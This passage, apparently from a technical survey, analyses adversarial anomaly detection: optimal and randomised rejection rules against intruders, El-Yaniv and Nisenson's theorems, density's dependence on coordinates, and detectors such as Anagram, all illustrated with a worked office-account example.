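This makes Q(x) proportional to P(x), as in the first line of the proof above. The hostile share h now affects how many false alarms are worth accepting.

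One limitation of the model is its assumption that the attacker keeps the reward even when the defender detects the attack. Dritsoula and colleagues think this is reasonable for a malicious app that earns money before the store removes it, but not for spam, which earns nothing if the filter catches it.

Roussillon and Loiseau, in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, drop that assumption and let the defender be unsure which of several types of attacker it faces. Their best rule sets a cap on what each type can expect to gain, and rejects each event just often enough to enforce the caps. For a card thief who gains the amount of a payment if it goes through and nothing otherwise, the rule for payments above the cap is

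rejection probability = 1 − cap / amount

With a cap of €70, the bank would reject 30% of €100 payments and 90% of €700 payments, and the thief would expect €70 from either. Roussillon and Loiseau computed such rules from the amounts of 284,807 real card transactions, with simulated thieves in place of the recorded frauds. The rule flagged about 90% of €700 payments when false alarms cost the least, and about 10% when they cost the most, which corresponds to a cap of roughly €630. The defender needs to know what each type of thief stands to gain, but doesn't need to know in advance how common each type is, since it can get that from a labelled sample of transactions.

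## When rejecting rare events is the right rule

Most detectors approximate low-density rejection rather than the rules derived from the game in the previous section. Whether that is a good choice depends on the attacker's set.

### The best rule against a known intruder

Suppose first that the company knows Q exactly. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, then gives the rule with the lowest pass rate at any tolerance:

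reject the events with the highest Q(x)/P(x) first, until the tolerance runs out

This is the buying order in El-Yaniv and Nisenson's investment comparison. To see why it works, suppose a rule rejects event x, where the ratio is 2, and accepts event y, where it is 5. Moving one percentage point of false alarms from x to y loses 2 points of detection and gains 5. The company can keep shifting false alarms this way until it rejects the events with the highest ratios. If rejecting the next event in the order would exceed the remaining false-alarm tolerance, a randomised rule can reject it part of the time, but a hard rule has to skip it.

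An intruder who picks uniformly from all possible events gives each one the same Q(x), so the ratio Q(x)/P(x) is highest where P(x) is lowest. Low-density rejection, the standard method, is then the best rule on average. In the office account it rejects 40% of a uniform intruder's actions, and no other rule with a 5% tolerance can reject more.

The attacks don't have to be exactly uniform. El-Yaniv and Nisenson note that rejecting rare events is the right rule for any Q if the ratio is higher for rare events than for common ones, and they call such distributions "lenient". The table below compares four intruders in the office account who differ in how strongly they favour the employee's common actions.

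| Intruder's proportions | Share of A | Rejected by low-density rejection | Rejected by the best rule for that Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Proportional to √P | 41% | 16% | 16% |
| Equal to P | 60% | 5% | 5% |
| Proportional to P² | 83% | 0.4% | 6.9% |

Low-density rejection remains the best rule as long as the intruder favours common actions less than the employee does. If the intruder copies the employee exactly, every rule that uses the whole tolerance does equally well. If the intruder favours common actions more than the employee does, the order of the ratios reverses, and the best rule uses its tolerance on A.

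### Two conditions on the attacker's set

A company that doesn't know Q has to judge a rule by its worst case over the attacker's set. El-Yaniv and Nisenson give two conditions on this set that together make low-density rejection the hard rule with the best worst case.

The first, Property A, is about pairs of events in which one is rarer than the other in normal use. If the set contains an intruder who prefers the more common event, it must also contain one who prefers the rarer event at least as strongly and is otherwise identical. Formally, for every pair of events with P(j) < P(k), and every Q in the set with Q(j) < Q(k), the set must contain a Q′ that agrees with Q on all other events and satisfies

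Q(j) + Q′(j) ≥ Q(k) + Q′(k)

Both distributions add up to 1 and agree elsewhere, so this is the same as requiring Q′(j) ≥ Q(k). The set of all distributions has Property A. So does the set containing only the uniform distribution, because that distribution gives every event the same probability. The set containing only P doesn't have it unless P is uniform.

Their Theorem 4 states that if the attacker's set has Property A, at least one of the best hard rules is monotone, meaning it never accepts an event while rejecting a more common one.

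Property C deals with ties. If two events are equally common in normal use, then for every Q in the set there must be another that swaps their probabilities and changes nothing else. An example with five events shows why this is needed. If P = (0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.05, 0.85) and the tolerance is 10%, low-density rejection can reject the events with probabilities 0.02 and 0.03 and only one of the two with probability 0.05. If every intruder in the set uses the third event more than the fourth, rejecting the fourth is a mistake, but this cannot be determined from P.

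Their Theorem 10 shows that if the set has Property C, low-density rejection does at least as well in the worst case as any other monotone hard rule within the tolerance. If the set also has Property A, at least one of the best hard rules is monotone, so low-density rejection is also among the best.

### The swapping argument

The proof of Theorem 4 starts from a best hard rule that is not monotone, so it accepts some event j and rejects a more common event k. Swapping the two decisions gives a new rule that rejects j and accepts k. False alarms fall by P(k) − P(j), so the new rule is still within the tolerance.

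It remains to check that the worst case is no worse. Let Q be the intruder whom the new rule rejects least often.

1. If Q(j) ≥ Q(k), the new rule rejects this intruder at least as often as the old rule did, because it has exchanged k for an event that the intruder uses at least as much.
2. If Q(j) < Q(k), Property A supplies a Q′ with Q′(k) ≤ Q(j). The old rule rejects Q′ no more often than the new rule rejects Q, since the two rates differ only in that one contains Q′(k) and the other Q(j).

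Either way, the old rule's worst case was at least as bad as the new rule's. We can then repeat the argument with another pair, and El-Yaniv and Nisenson (2006) show that this takes at most as many swaps as there are events.

Suppose the office detector rejects D (sharing a file outside the company) but accepts E (forwarding all mail). Rejecting E instead of D cuts false alarms from 4% to 1%, which leaves exactly enough tolerance to reject D as well.

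### An optimal rule can still guarantee nothing

The set of all distributions has both properties, so low-density rejection is an optimal hard rule against an unrestricted intruder. But it is optimal only because no usable hard rule, including this one, can guarantee a rejection rate above zero against such an intruder. A vendor could therefore truthfully call a detector that uses this rule worst-case optimal, even though it is not guaranteed to catch the intruder.

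The theorem is useful only if the set has both properties and also prevents the intruder from using only accepted events. Suppose the office intruder's task requires several types of action, so no type can make up more than 30% of the total. Exchanging two probabilities never breaks this limit, so the set has both properties. A, B and C can then account for at most 90% of the intruder's actions, so low-density rejection guarantees a rejection rate of at least 10%. A hard rule that rejects only D, or only E, guarantees nothing, because the intruder can spread the work over the other four types.

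### Where low-density rejection fails

El-Yaniv and Nisenson give two small counterexamples. In the first, the detector must use a hard rule with a tolerance of 10%:

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal use, P | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| Intruder, Q | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 |

The tolerance allows rejecting event 1 or event 2, but not both. Low-density rejection rejects event 1 and catches the intruder 1% of the time. Rejecting event 2 instead catches the intruder 2% of the time. Rejecting event 2 is also better for any set in which every intruder uses event 2 more than event 1 by at least some fixed amount. Neither rule would be much use in practice, since the intruder passes at least 98% of the time, but the example shows that the rarest events are not always the right ones to reject.

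The second counterexample allows randomised rules. Normal use is P = (0.2, 0.8), the intruder's distribution is Q = (0.1, 0.9), and the tolerance is again 10%. If the rule uses the whole tolerance on the rare event, it rejects that event half the time and catches the intruder 5% of the time. If it uses the tolerance on the common event instead, it rejects that event with probability 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 and catches the intruder 0.125 × 0.9 = 11.25% of the time. So the best rule is (0, 0.125), which always accepts the rare event. The same rule is best for any set in which every intruder uses the common event more than four times as often as the rare one. The user's own ratio is four, so these are the intruders who favour the common event more than the user does.

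In both examples, the intruder acts as if they had watched normal use. If the company leaves rarer behaviour out of the attacker's set because such an intruder has no reason to use it, Property A fails, and tolerance used on rare events is largely wasted.

But the waste doesn't always matter. In the office account, A, B and C are each more common than the 5% tolerance, so no permitted hard rule can reject any of them. Low-density rejection rejects D and E, which is everything a permitted hard rule could reject, so it does at least as well as any other hard rule against every intruder. It also catches careless intruders. The choice of hard rule starts to matter when the detector distinguishes so many events that each is rare enough to reject.

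### Continuous measurements

Many detectors measure continuous quantities, such as the delay between keystrokes. Any exact value then has probability zero, so the detector has to use density, the probability per unit of the measurement. To reject low-density values, it finds the minimum-volume set, the smallest region that contains a share 1 − δ of normal use, and rejects everything outside it.

Suppose a user's delays follow a bell curve with a mean of 200 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 30. With a tolerance of 5%, the minimum-volume set runs from about 141 to 259 milliseconds. Many other rules have the same false alarm rate, including one that rejects a strip less than 4 milliseconds wide around 200 and accepts everything else.

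That rule would catch a program that always plays back the user's average delay, whereas low-density rejection would always accept it. But an intruder who knew about the strip could aim for 205 milliseconds instead and always pass.

El-Yaniv and Nisenson extend their theorem to this setting by replacing pairs of events with pairs of regions. Their condition applies to any two separate regions that contain equal shares of normal use, one at least as large as the other. If the attacker's set contains an intruder who prefers the smaller region, it must also contain one who prefers the larger region at least as strongly and behaves identically everywhere else. Then low-density rejection is again the best hard rule, and Property C is no longer necessary. In the typing example, the strip around 200 and the two tails outside 141 to 259 each hold 5% of normal use, and the tails are far larger. Someone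 who has learned the user's rhythm will prefer the strip, so a set made up only of such people fails the condition.

### Learning the region from examples

El-Yaniv and Nisenson also show how to find the minimum-volume set with an ordinary two-class learning program. Their 2006 paper proves, for a finite list of events, that low-density rejection is equivalent to separating normal use from a uniform distribution under a cap on false alarms. The 2010 paper turns this into a procedure for continuous data:

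1. Lay a grid over the space of measurements and keep only the cells that contain at least one normal example.
2. Generate as many artificial points as there are real examples, choosing an occupied cell at random each time and then a random position inside it.
3. Train a two-class program to score how likely a point is to be real rather than artificial.
4. Set a threshold so that a share of the normal examples slightly below δ scores lower.
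5. Reject any new event that scores below the threshold or lands in an unoccupied cell.

The procedure works because the artificial points have the same density, u, throughout the occupied cells. With equal numbers of real and artificial points, the probability that a point is real is

p(x) / (p(x) + u)

which rises with p(x). The score therefore ranks points by density, although the program never estimates the density itself. Confining the artificial points to occupied cells avoids filling an enormous space with points that would teach the program nothing.

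El-Yaniv and Nisenson prove that the procedure is consistent if the two-class program is, meaning that the learned rule almost surely approaches low-density rejection as the number of examples grows without limit. Some well-known methods lack this property. Vert and Vert pointed out in 2006 that the one-class support vector machine's region is not guaranteed to approach the smallest one. In the same year, Davenport, Baraniuk and Scott trained a two-class machine against uniform points and found much smaller regions at about the same false alarm rate.

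### What consistency leaves open

Consistency only describes what happens as the number of examples grows without limit, but a company's log is finite. The threshold is the easier part to check. El-Yaniv and Nisenson quote a standard formula for how far the false alarm rate typically falls from its target. With a 5% target, the typical miss is about 0.7 percentage points if the threshold is set on 1,000 normal examples, and 2.2 points if it is set on 100. The formula assumes that the examples are independent and were not used in training, but consecutive actions from one working day are not independent.

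Their proof also uses a safety margin below the tolerance, for example one divided by the cube root of the number of examples. At a 5% tolerance, that margin takes up the whole tolerance until the company has more than 8,000 examples, and it still takes up half at 64,000. Other margins can shrink faster, though not quite as fast as one over the square root.

Unoccupied cells also cause false alarms, because some legitimate behaviour will fall where no training example did. El-Yaniv and Nisenson cite a bound on the share that does. The bound depends on how many cells contain exactly one example, but even if no cell does, the company needs about 34,000 examples to be 95% sure that less than 5% of normal use falls in unoccupied cells. The true share may be much smaller, but the company can't assume so.

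Larger cells reduce this problem but make the boundary cruder. With the cell size that El-Yaniv and Nisenson suggest, halving the side of each cell takes 16 times as many examples if the detector uses two measurements, and 4,096 times as many if it uses ten. They leave open which cell size is best for a finite sample.

More data brings the learned rule closer to low-density rejection, but it doesn't make low-density rejection any better at detecting an intruder who types at the user's average speed.

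### Density depends on the choice of coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raised an objection that would apply even with unlimited data. A probability density changes when someone expresses the same measurement in another way. If f is an invertible change of coordinates, such as replacing a delay with a speed, then

density at f(x) in the new coordinates = density at x in the old ones / |f′(x)|

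Where f squeezes values together the density rises, and where it spreads them apart the density falls.

A detector that rejects the lowest-density values first can reject different keystrokes depending on whether it measures delay or speed. Suppose that a user's typing delays have a density of 0.004 per millisecond at 100 milliseconds and 0.001 at 400. A detector that measures delay will reject the 400-millisecond keystroke first. Another detector records the same keystrokes as speeds of 10 and 2.5 keys per second, where the densities are 0.04 and 0.16. The slower keystroke now has four times the density of the faster one, so this detector will reject the faster one first.

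Le Lan and Dinh argue that whether something is an anomaly shouldn't depend on the coordinates used to describe it. They prove that, under mild conditions, a choice of coordinates can give each point any density, and so rank the points in any order. Knowing that normal data follows a familiar distribution doesn't solve this, because with two or more measurements, for any two points, some change of coordinates preserves the whole distribution but swaps their densities.

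*Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) works through a simple case in which normal data follows a bell curve and the anomalies lie to one side. Replacing each value by its percentile in normal use makes the distribution of normal data uniform, which leaves no low-density region for a detector to flag.

Lists of separate events have a related problem, since someone has to decide what counts as one event. Suppose the office software starts recording which document the employee opens, and A splits into 600 events, one per document, each with a probability of 0.1%. Forwarding all mail still has a probability of 1%, which is now ten times that of opening any particular document. At a 5% tolerance, low-density rejection rejects 50 of the documents and accepts the forwarding.

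The ratio Q(x)/P(x) doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, because changing coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. Le Lan and Dinh therefore recommend scoring events by a ratio with an explicit "background" distribution in place of the intruder's distribution. Low-density rejection is the special case with a uniform background, but a distribution that is uniform in delay is not uniform in speed. A designer who uses this rule therefore makes an implicit assumption about intruders when choosing coordinates. The guarantee of δ/P(S) from the previous section doesn't depend on coordinates, because P(S) is the probability of a set of events, not a density.

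### Replies from 2025 and 2026

Many researchers now accept that a perfect density model is not enough to detect anomalies, and *Machine Learning* (2025), a review with examples from particle physics, repeats this conclusion without disputing it. Others have recently replied that density still works well in suitable coordinates.

Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, accept that density depends on the space in which it is measured. They use the Neyman–Pearson lemma to show that ranking by density is optimal in any space where the anomalies are uniformly distributed. They suggest that some change of coordinates can always make the anomalies uniform, but leave the proof to future work. Even if this is proved, choosing those coordinates requires knowing where the anomalies lie, which is what Le Lan and Dinh want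 designers to state.

Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, attribute earlier failures to the use of raw pixels. They first passed images through an encoder, a trained network that converts a picture into a list of features, and then estimated density among those features. They measured how often a normal image scored as more normal than an outside one, where guessing would give 50%. With three encoders, the same density method averaged 64%, 87% and 93%. Rival methods rose and fell by similar amounts. The best result matched the state of the art, which supports the view that density is usable, but the spread shows how much the results depend on the encoder's features.

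Security logs are more like tables than photographs, and density scoring seems to work better on tables. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, compared it with 13 other methods on 47 tabular data sets. Density scoring had the best average on the same measure, 86%, and did worse than guessing on only one data set. They contrast this with an earlier experiment in which a model trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave pictures of house numbers the higher density about 94% of the time. They attribute the difference to tables having fewer measurements, with weaker links between them.

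Their data sets contain ordinary anomalies, though, and not people who have studied the normal records. Kim and colleagues also derive when outsiders will look more normal, on average, than normal data does. It happens when

variety of P − variety of Q > distance of Q from P

Here variety means entropy, which measures how unpredictable a distribution is, and distance means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Both are in bits. In the office account, the employee's actions have an entropy of 1.53 bits. If an intruder always chooses A, the intruder's actions have zero entropy and a divergence of 0.74 bits from P, so the condition holds easily. An intruder who observes normal use can therefore cause the same failure in a five-row table that house numbers cause in an image model.

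When a detector takes many measurements, an intruder can stand out by being too close to average. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) notes that the region of highest density can lie outside the region where nearly all the data falls. Suppose a detector takes 100 independent measurements, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The density is highest where every measurement is exactly average, but a real user is almost always about 10 units away from that point, because small deviations add up. An intruder who reproduces all 100 averages lands on the densest point, so a rule that rejects only low-density points always accepts them. A rule that rejected everything within 8 units of that point would always catch this intruder, with a false alarm rate of only about 0.2%, but it would miss an intruder who also copied the user's natural variation.

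## Randomised rules and the intruder who must differ from normal use

A detector can guarantee better results than a coin toss only under some assumption that keeps the intruder away from the events the detector accepts. So far that assumption has come from the purpose of the attack. El-Yaniv and Nisenson instead assume that the intruder's distribution Q lies at least Λ bits from normal use. The intruder may choose any such Q and knows everything about the detector except the outcomes of its random choices. The best rule is then usually randomised, and ordinary software can compute it.

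### The distance and its direction

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the intruder's distribution from the user's:

D(Q||P) = Σ Q(x) · log₂( Q(x) / P(x) ) ≥ Λ

The sum averages over the intruder's own events, so it is large when the intruder mostly does things that the user rarely does. An intruder who repeats one event x lies log₂(1/P(x)) bits away. In the office account, some familiar intruders lie at these distances:

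| Intruder | D(Q\|\|P), in bits |
|---|---|
| Copies the employee | 0 |
| Opens documents 70% of the time, downloads 30% | 0.63 |
| Always opens documents (A) | 0.74 |
| Picks uniformly among the five types | 1.15 |
| Always downloads (C) | 3.32 |
| Always shares files outside (D) | 4.64 |
| Always forwards mail (E) | 6.64 |

No distribution lies further away than the last one, so a Λ above 6.64 would leave the attacker's set empty.

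The order of P and Q matters. The reverse divergence, D(P||Q), averages over the employee's events, and it is infinite if the employee ever does something that the intruder never does. An intruder who only opens documents never forwards mail, and therefore satisfies D(P||Q) ≥ Λ for every Λ. So does an intruder who copies the employee almost perfectly but leaves out E. El-Yaniv and Nisenson call this version of the constraint vacuous, because the intruder can behave exactly as an unrestricted one would.

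The difference also shows in their investment comparison, where the detector earns Q(x)/P(x) for each unit of tolerance it spends on event x. A large D(Q||P) means that this return is high, on average, for the events the intruder uses, so some events are worth spending tolerance on. A large D(P||Q) means only that the return is low for much of what the employee does.

The results also hold for other distances, including the squared Euclidean distance. The main requirement is that the distance grows whenever the intruder moves all the probability of one event to a rarer one. Attacker's sets based on such a distance have Property A. The set based on D(Q||P) also has Property C, so low-density rejection is the best hard rule against that set.

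### Why the best attack uses at most two events

Suppose an intruder mixes three events. The intruder can shift probability among them along a straight line, keeping the total at 1 and the rejection rate unchanged. The divergence from P is strictly convex, so it curves upwards along this line and must rise in at least one direction. If the intruder keeps going that way until one of the three probabilities reaches zero, the result is a mix of two events with the same rejection rate and a greater divergence from P. The intruder can normally use the extra divergence to do more of whichever event the detector rejects less.

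El-Yaniv and Nisenson prove with Lagrange multipliers that every optimal attack uses at most two events unless the detector's rule is vulnerable. They call a rule vulnerable if one of the events it rejects least often is rare enough to satisfy the constraint alone. The intruder can then repeat that event, or may do just as well by spreading the attack over several equally good events. If even the best rule is vulnerable, the detector can do no better than reject every event with probability δ.

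Against any other rule, the best attack lies exactly Λ bits from P. It combines one event with a probability below 2^−Λ and one with a probability above it, unless some event has a probability of exactly 2^−Λ, in which case the intruder may use that event alone. For a rare event l and a common event h, the rare event's share q is the solution of

q · log₂(q / P(l)) + (1 − q) · log₂((1 − q) / P(h)) = Λ

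There is always exactly one solution between 0 and 1. The intruder would like to do h all the time, and q is the smallest share of l that satisfies the constraint.

### The linear program

The detector now has to consider only a short list of attacks, and another result shortens the list of rules. El-Yaniv and Nisenson define Property B, which is like Property A but compares the ratios Q(x)/P(x) instead of the probabilities Q(x). If the attacker's set has this property, as it does here, at least one of the best randomised rules never rejects a common event more often than a rarer one, and rejects equally common events equally often.

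Events can therefore be grouped into levels, numbered from the rarest (1) to the most common (K). Level i contains nᵢ events, each with probability pᵢ, and the detector rejects each of them with probability rᵢ. Let z be the guaranteed rejection rate. The program is to make z as large as possible, subject to

Σ nᵢ · pᵢ · rᵢ = δ

1 ≥ r₁ ≥ r₂ ≥ … ≥ r_K ≥ 0

r_w ≥ z

q · r_l + (1 − q) · r_h ≥ z, for every rare level l and common level h

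The first line uses the whole tolerance, and the second puts the levels in order. In the third, w is the most common level whose events satisfy the distance constraint on their own, so this line covers an intruder who repeats one event. The last line covers attacks that use two events, with a separate q for each pair. The best guaranteed pass rate is 1 − z.

El-Yaniv and Nisenson left out the third line in 2006 and added it in 2010. It makes a difference only when every event satisfies the constraint on its own, because there are then no pairs and nothing else in the program would limit z. In all other cases the pairs already imply the third line.

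With 50 levels, the program has at most 625 attacks to check, which takes a computer very little time. El-Yaniv and Nisenson also looked for a formula that would give z directly, but did not find one.

### The office account at 4 bits

With Λ = 4, the dividing line between rare and common events is 2^−4, or 6.25%. D and E are rare, and A, B and C are common, which gives six pairs of one rare and one common event. The table shows how well each attack does against low-density rejection, which always rejects D and E, and against the rule the program finds.

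| Events in the attack | Share of the rare event | Rejected by low-density rejection | Rejected by the best randomised rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| E and C | 50.5% | 50.5% | 57.8% |
| E and B | 63.5% | 63.5% | 63.5% |
| E and A | 70.1% | 70.1% | 70.1% |
| D and C | 89.0% | 89.0% | 57.9% |
| D and B | 91.5% | 91.5% | 57.8% |
| D and A | 92.9% | 92.9% | 58.7% |

Under low-density rejection, the intruder does best by forwarding mail and downloading files in about equal proportions, and passes 49.5% of the time. Downloads are the best events to mix with forwarding because they are the rarest that the detector accepts. Each download adds 3.32 bits towards the required distance of 4 bits, while a document would add only 0.74, so the intruder needs fewer forwardings to reach it.

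Low-density rejection spends four fifths of its tolerance on D, which this intruder never uses. The program moves some of it to C. In the order A to E, the new rule is

r = (0, 0, 0.147, 0.632, 1)

Its false alarm rate is 0.10 × 0.147 + 0.04 × 0.632 + 0.01 × 1 = 5%, the same as before. The mix of E and C now passes 42.2% of the time. Moving even more tolerance to C would not help, because the intruder would switch to D with a little B, which also passes 42.2% of the time.

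A company could not get this result by switching at random between hard rules that each stay within the 5% tolerance, because none of them can reject C. On about 15% of decisions, the detector has to act like a stricter rule that rejects downloads, and it makes up for this by being lenient on D at other times.

The advantage depends strongly on Λ:

| Λ, in bits | Best hard rule: pass rate | Best randomised rule: pass rate |
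|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 93.1% |
| 2 | 100% | 89.5% |
| 3 | 100% | 72.9% |
| 4 | 49.5% | 42.2% |
| 5 | 25.0% | 19.8% |
| 6 | 7.7% | 6.2% |

A hard rule guarantees nothing until Λ passes 3.32 bits, the distance of an intruder who only downloads. Randomising helps most when Λ is just below 3.32. When Λ is 6 bits, the intruder has to forward mail almost all the time, which any sensible rule detects.

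### Simulations, and a case with no gain

El-Yaniv and Nisenson ran the same comparison on artificial data, with 50 events, a tolerance of 5%, and values of Λ up to 12.5 bits. For each value of Λ, they generated 50 random distributions of normal use from each of two families. The first family had arbitrary random probabilities, except that one event was always rare enough for some attack to reach the required distance. The second family consisted of bell curves of random width, cut into 50 bins.

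Both kinds of rule did badly at small Λ. As Λ grew, the randomised rule had a clearly lower worst-case pass rate than the hard one, until Λ was large enough for the difference to disappear. Other numbers of events and other tolerances gave similar curves. The office table shows the same pattern for the same reason. At a large Λ, the rare events are so rare that a hard rule can reject all of them and stay within the tolerance. In these simulations the detector knew P exactly, and none of the distributions came from real users, so the size of the gain in a working system is unknown.

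In one of their examples, the program's best rule does no better than the coin. Normal use consists of sixteen events with probability 0.05 each and one with probability 0.2. The tolerance and the best guaranteed rejection rate are both 20%, and Λ is 3 bits. The intruder picks one of the sixteen rare events and does it about 75% of the time, and does the common event the rest of the time. This is far from P because the user spreads the same activity over sixteen events. But the detector has no information about which rare event the intruder will pick, and the sixteen together make up 80% of normal use, which is more than the intruder's 75%.

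At 3.2 bits the intruder's share of rare events reaches 80%, the same as the user's. El-Yaniv and Nisenson report that the program then has solutions other than the coin, but none has a better guarantee. They tried tolerances from 0.1% to 99.9% and saw no change. The coin is still better than any hard rule here. A hard rule with a 20% tolerance must accept at least twelve of the sixteen rare events, so the intruder can repeat one of those and always pass.

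### Fixing the pass rate instead

Some operators have to keep the share of intruders who get through below a limit, and want as few false alarms as possible. El-Yaniv and Nisenson give the example of passport control, where the authorities may set a maximum pass rate for intruders. Another example is a second spam filter placed behind an ordinary one. A user might accept letting through one in a hundred messages of a new kind of spam, but wants to lose as little real mail as possible.

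They call this the dual problem. It minimises the false alarm rate under the same constraints, with the required rejection rate in place of z. They prove that the two problems have the same solutions, provided neither error can be reduced to zero. For example, a rule with the lowest pass rate at 5% false alarms also has the lowest false alarm rate at that pass rate.

For the office account at 4 bits, the dual problem shows how quickly a stricter limit becomes expensive:

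| Highest pass rate allowed | Lowest false alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 42.2% | 5% |
| 30% | 12.4% |
| 20% | 41.4% |

To get down to 20%, the detector has to reject a third of all document openings. Even an intruder who has to forward mail for most of the day does enough ordinary things in between that the detector can gain the last few percentage points only by rejecting a lot of normal use.

### Who is at least 4 bits away?

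El-Yaniv and Nisenson write that the distance constraint is consistent with an adversary who can't eavesdrop on the user, because it rules out distributions concentrated on the user's common events. The constraint therefore excludes the observing intruder, whom they describe elsewhere in the paper. An intruder who has watched the employee and only opens documents is 0.74 bits away, and the best rule for Λ = 4 accepts that intruder every time.

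At 4 bits, the constraint also means that every intruder in the set performs D or E at least half the time. An intruder who picks actions at random is only 1.15 bits from normal use, and so falls outside the set. This intruder passes 60% of the time under low-density rejection and 64% under the randomised rule, compared with the "worst-case" figure of 42.2%. The clumsy intruder does better than the clever one because the calculation excludes anyone who behaves so much like the employee.

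The same value of Λ can also have very different effects in different systems. Suppose again that the software records which of 600 documents the employee opens, each with a probability of 0.1%. Opening the same document all day is now almost 10 bits from normal use, so it easily satisfies the constraint. Because the document can't be predicted, the detector faces the same limit as against an intruder who needs A. The guaranteed pass rate therefore rises from 42% to at least 91.7%, although the intruder and the constraint are unchanged. This is the sixteen-event example on a larger scale.

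An assessor who uses the constraint should therefore translate Λ back into behaviour, by listing which intruders it admits, before relying on the result.

### Where Λ could come from

The program needs a value for Λ, which records of normal use don't supply. El-Yaniv and Nisenson expect that in most applications something about possible intruders will be known or can be assumed. For biometric authentication, they suggest measuring the gap between people. A study might establish with high confidence that at least 99.9% of the population lies 10 bits or more from any given member. In a system with several factors, such as a password and a typing rhythm, one could measure a gap for each factor and assume that the intruder knows all the others. A few recorded attacks could also provide a rough estimate.

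They offer this as a possibility and report no measurements. It would be a reasonable way to set Λ for an intruder who finds an unlocked laptop and types as they always do. It would not work for an imitator, because the study measures how people behave when they aren't imitating anyone. A person whose habits put them 10 bits from a colleague may get much closer after an afternoon of practice. A claim about imitators would need measurements of people trying to imitate, preferably those who do it best.

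The distance is also hard to estimate because the events that contribute most to it are the ones the company has seen least often. If the true probability of E is 0.5% and the company estimates 1%, its estimate of the distance for an intruder who only forwards mail is one bit too low.

### A fresh toss or a stored one

The 42.2% guarantee requires the detector to toss a new coin for each event. Many practical systems instead choose something at random once, keep it secret, and reuse it, which makes the detector a hard rule that the intruder doesn't know yet.

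Suppose the company applies the office rule by deciding at installation, once and for all, whether to reject D, with probability 63%, and whether to reject C, with probability 15%. The false alarm rate averaged over many installations is still 5%. At any single company it may be as low as 1% or as high as 15%, so some operators will exceed their tolerance every day.

The intruder gains more from the change. In 37% of installations the detector always accepts D. An intruder who sees the employee share a file outside the company without an alarm can do the same all day, satisfy the 4-bit constraint, and pass every time. With fresh tosses, the same observation would reveal little, and each file shared would pass only 37% of the time.

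If the intruder learns all the stored decisions, the average pass rate over installations is about 67%. Low-density rejection, which uses no secret, limits the same intruder to 49.5%. The stored version does worse in this case because it sometimes accepts D, which a hard rule with this tolerance can always reject.

With fresh tosses, the same action may succeed in the morning and fail in the afternoon, which is hard to explain to an employee. A patient intruder also gets another chance with each attempt.

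### Randomised detectors in practice

The best-known randomised detector is probably Anagram, which inspects the contents of network packets. Wang, Parekh and Stolfo, in *Anagram*, built it after other researchers had shown that an attack could pass their earlier detector by padding itself with normal-looking bytes. The earlier detector counted how often each byte value occurred. Anagram instead records every distinct n-gram, a run of n consecutive bytes, that appears in normal traffic. It scores a new packet by

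score = number of n-grams not seen in training / total number of n-grams

and gives extra weight to n-grams that occur in known attacks.

In a test on a university web server, with 90 hours of traffic for training and 72 for testing, runs of five bytes were enough to detect all the attacks with a false alarm rate of about 0.006% of packets. A version that tracked frequencies had a false alarm rate of about 0.09% when detecting all the attacks. The attacks were real worms and viruses, but nobody had adapted them to this server, so these are average-case figures.

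Padding can still lower the score by adding familiar n-grams to the total. If 50 of a packet's 1,000 n-grams are new, the score is 5%, and adding another 1,000 familiar ones would halve it. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed randomising which portions of a packet Anagram examines, so an attacker can't easily guess where to put the padding or how much to add.

The choice of portions depends on a secret mask. *Randomized anagram revisited* (2014) shows that an adversary who can send chosen inputs for a short time can recover the mask, and describes an efficient algorithm and a prototype that do so. Knowing the mask makes evasion easier than it would be without randomisation, as in the office example with stored tosses. The paper also proposes a simple countermeasure.

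Bruschi, Cavallaro and Lanzi, in *An Efficient Technique for Preventing Mimicry and Impossible Paths Execution Attacks*, randomise a program's normal behaviour itself. Their detector watches system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, and raises an alarm at unfamiliar sequences. An attacker who knows the familiar sequences can hide an attack inside one of them. To prevent this, a module in the operating system follows selected calls with dummy calls that have no effect. The detector learns the resulting sequences, which the attacker has never seen.

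The module also checks which part of the program each call comes from. It adds no dummy calls to those made by injected code, so if an attacker replays the program's original sequence, the detector doesn't recognise it. Earlier researchers had listed 22 calls that can be used to take control of the machine. To save time, the module protects only these and the calls leading up to them.

The experiments measured only the time the module added to system calls, which was 5.9% on a test web server. Bruschi and colleagues argue from the design that the module stops the simplest form of imitation, but they acknowledge that an attacker could still get through by predicting the altered sequence or using more advanced techniques. The module chooses its dummy calls during the learning phase and then repeats them, so anyone who can record the altered sequences, as the detector does, can learn them.

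### Learning a randomised rule from its decisions

Fresh randomness is harder for an intruder to work out, but how much harder depends on the options the detector chooses between. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, study filters trained on both good and bad examples, such as spam filters. They first show that an attacker can copy any fixed filter that the defender could learn efficiently. The attacker collects the filter's decisions and trains the same kind of learning program on them, so a better learning program helps both sides.

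They then let the defender choose between two filters at random for each message, using the first with probability p. If the filters disagree on a share Δ of messages, the attacker's best copy will wrongly predict this share of decisions:

attacker's error = Δ · min(p, 1 − p)

Choosing between the two filters by an even coin toss maximises the attacker's misprediction rate at Δ/2, where Δ is the share of messages on which the filters disagree. But two accurate filters can't disagree very often. If each is wrong about 3% of messages, they disagree on at most 6%, and the attacker mispredicts at most 3% of decisions. To make the attacker mispredict more often, the defender would have to use a less accurate filter.

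Experiments on the Enron collection of company e-mails supported this. Vorobeychik and Li gave two filters separate halves of the features and used each equally often. This made the filters harder to copy when the defender had few training messages. With more messages, the two filters became more alike and most of the advantage disappeared.

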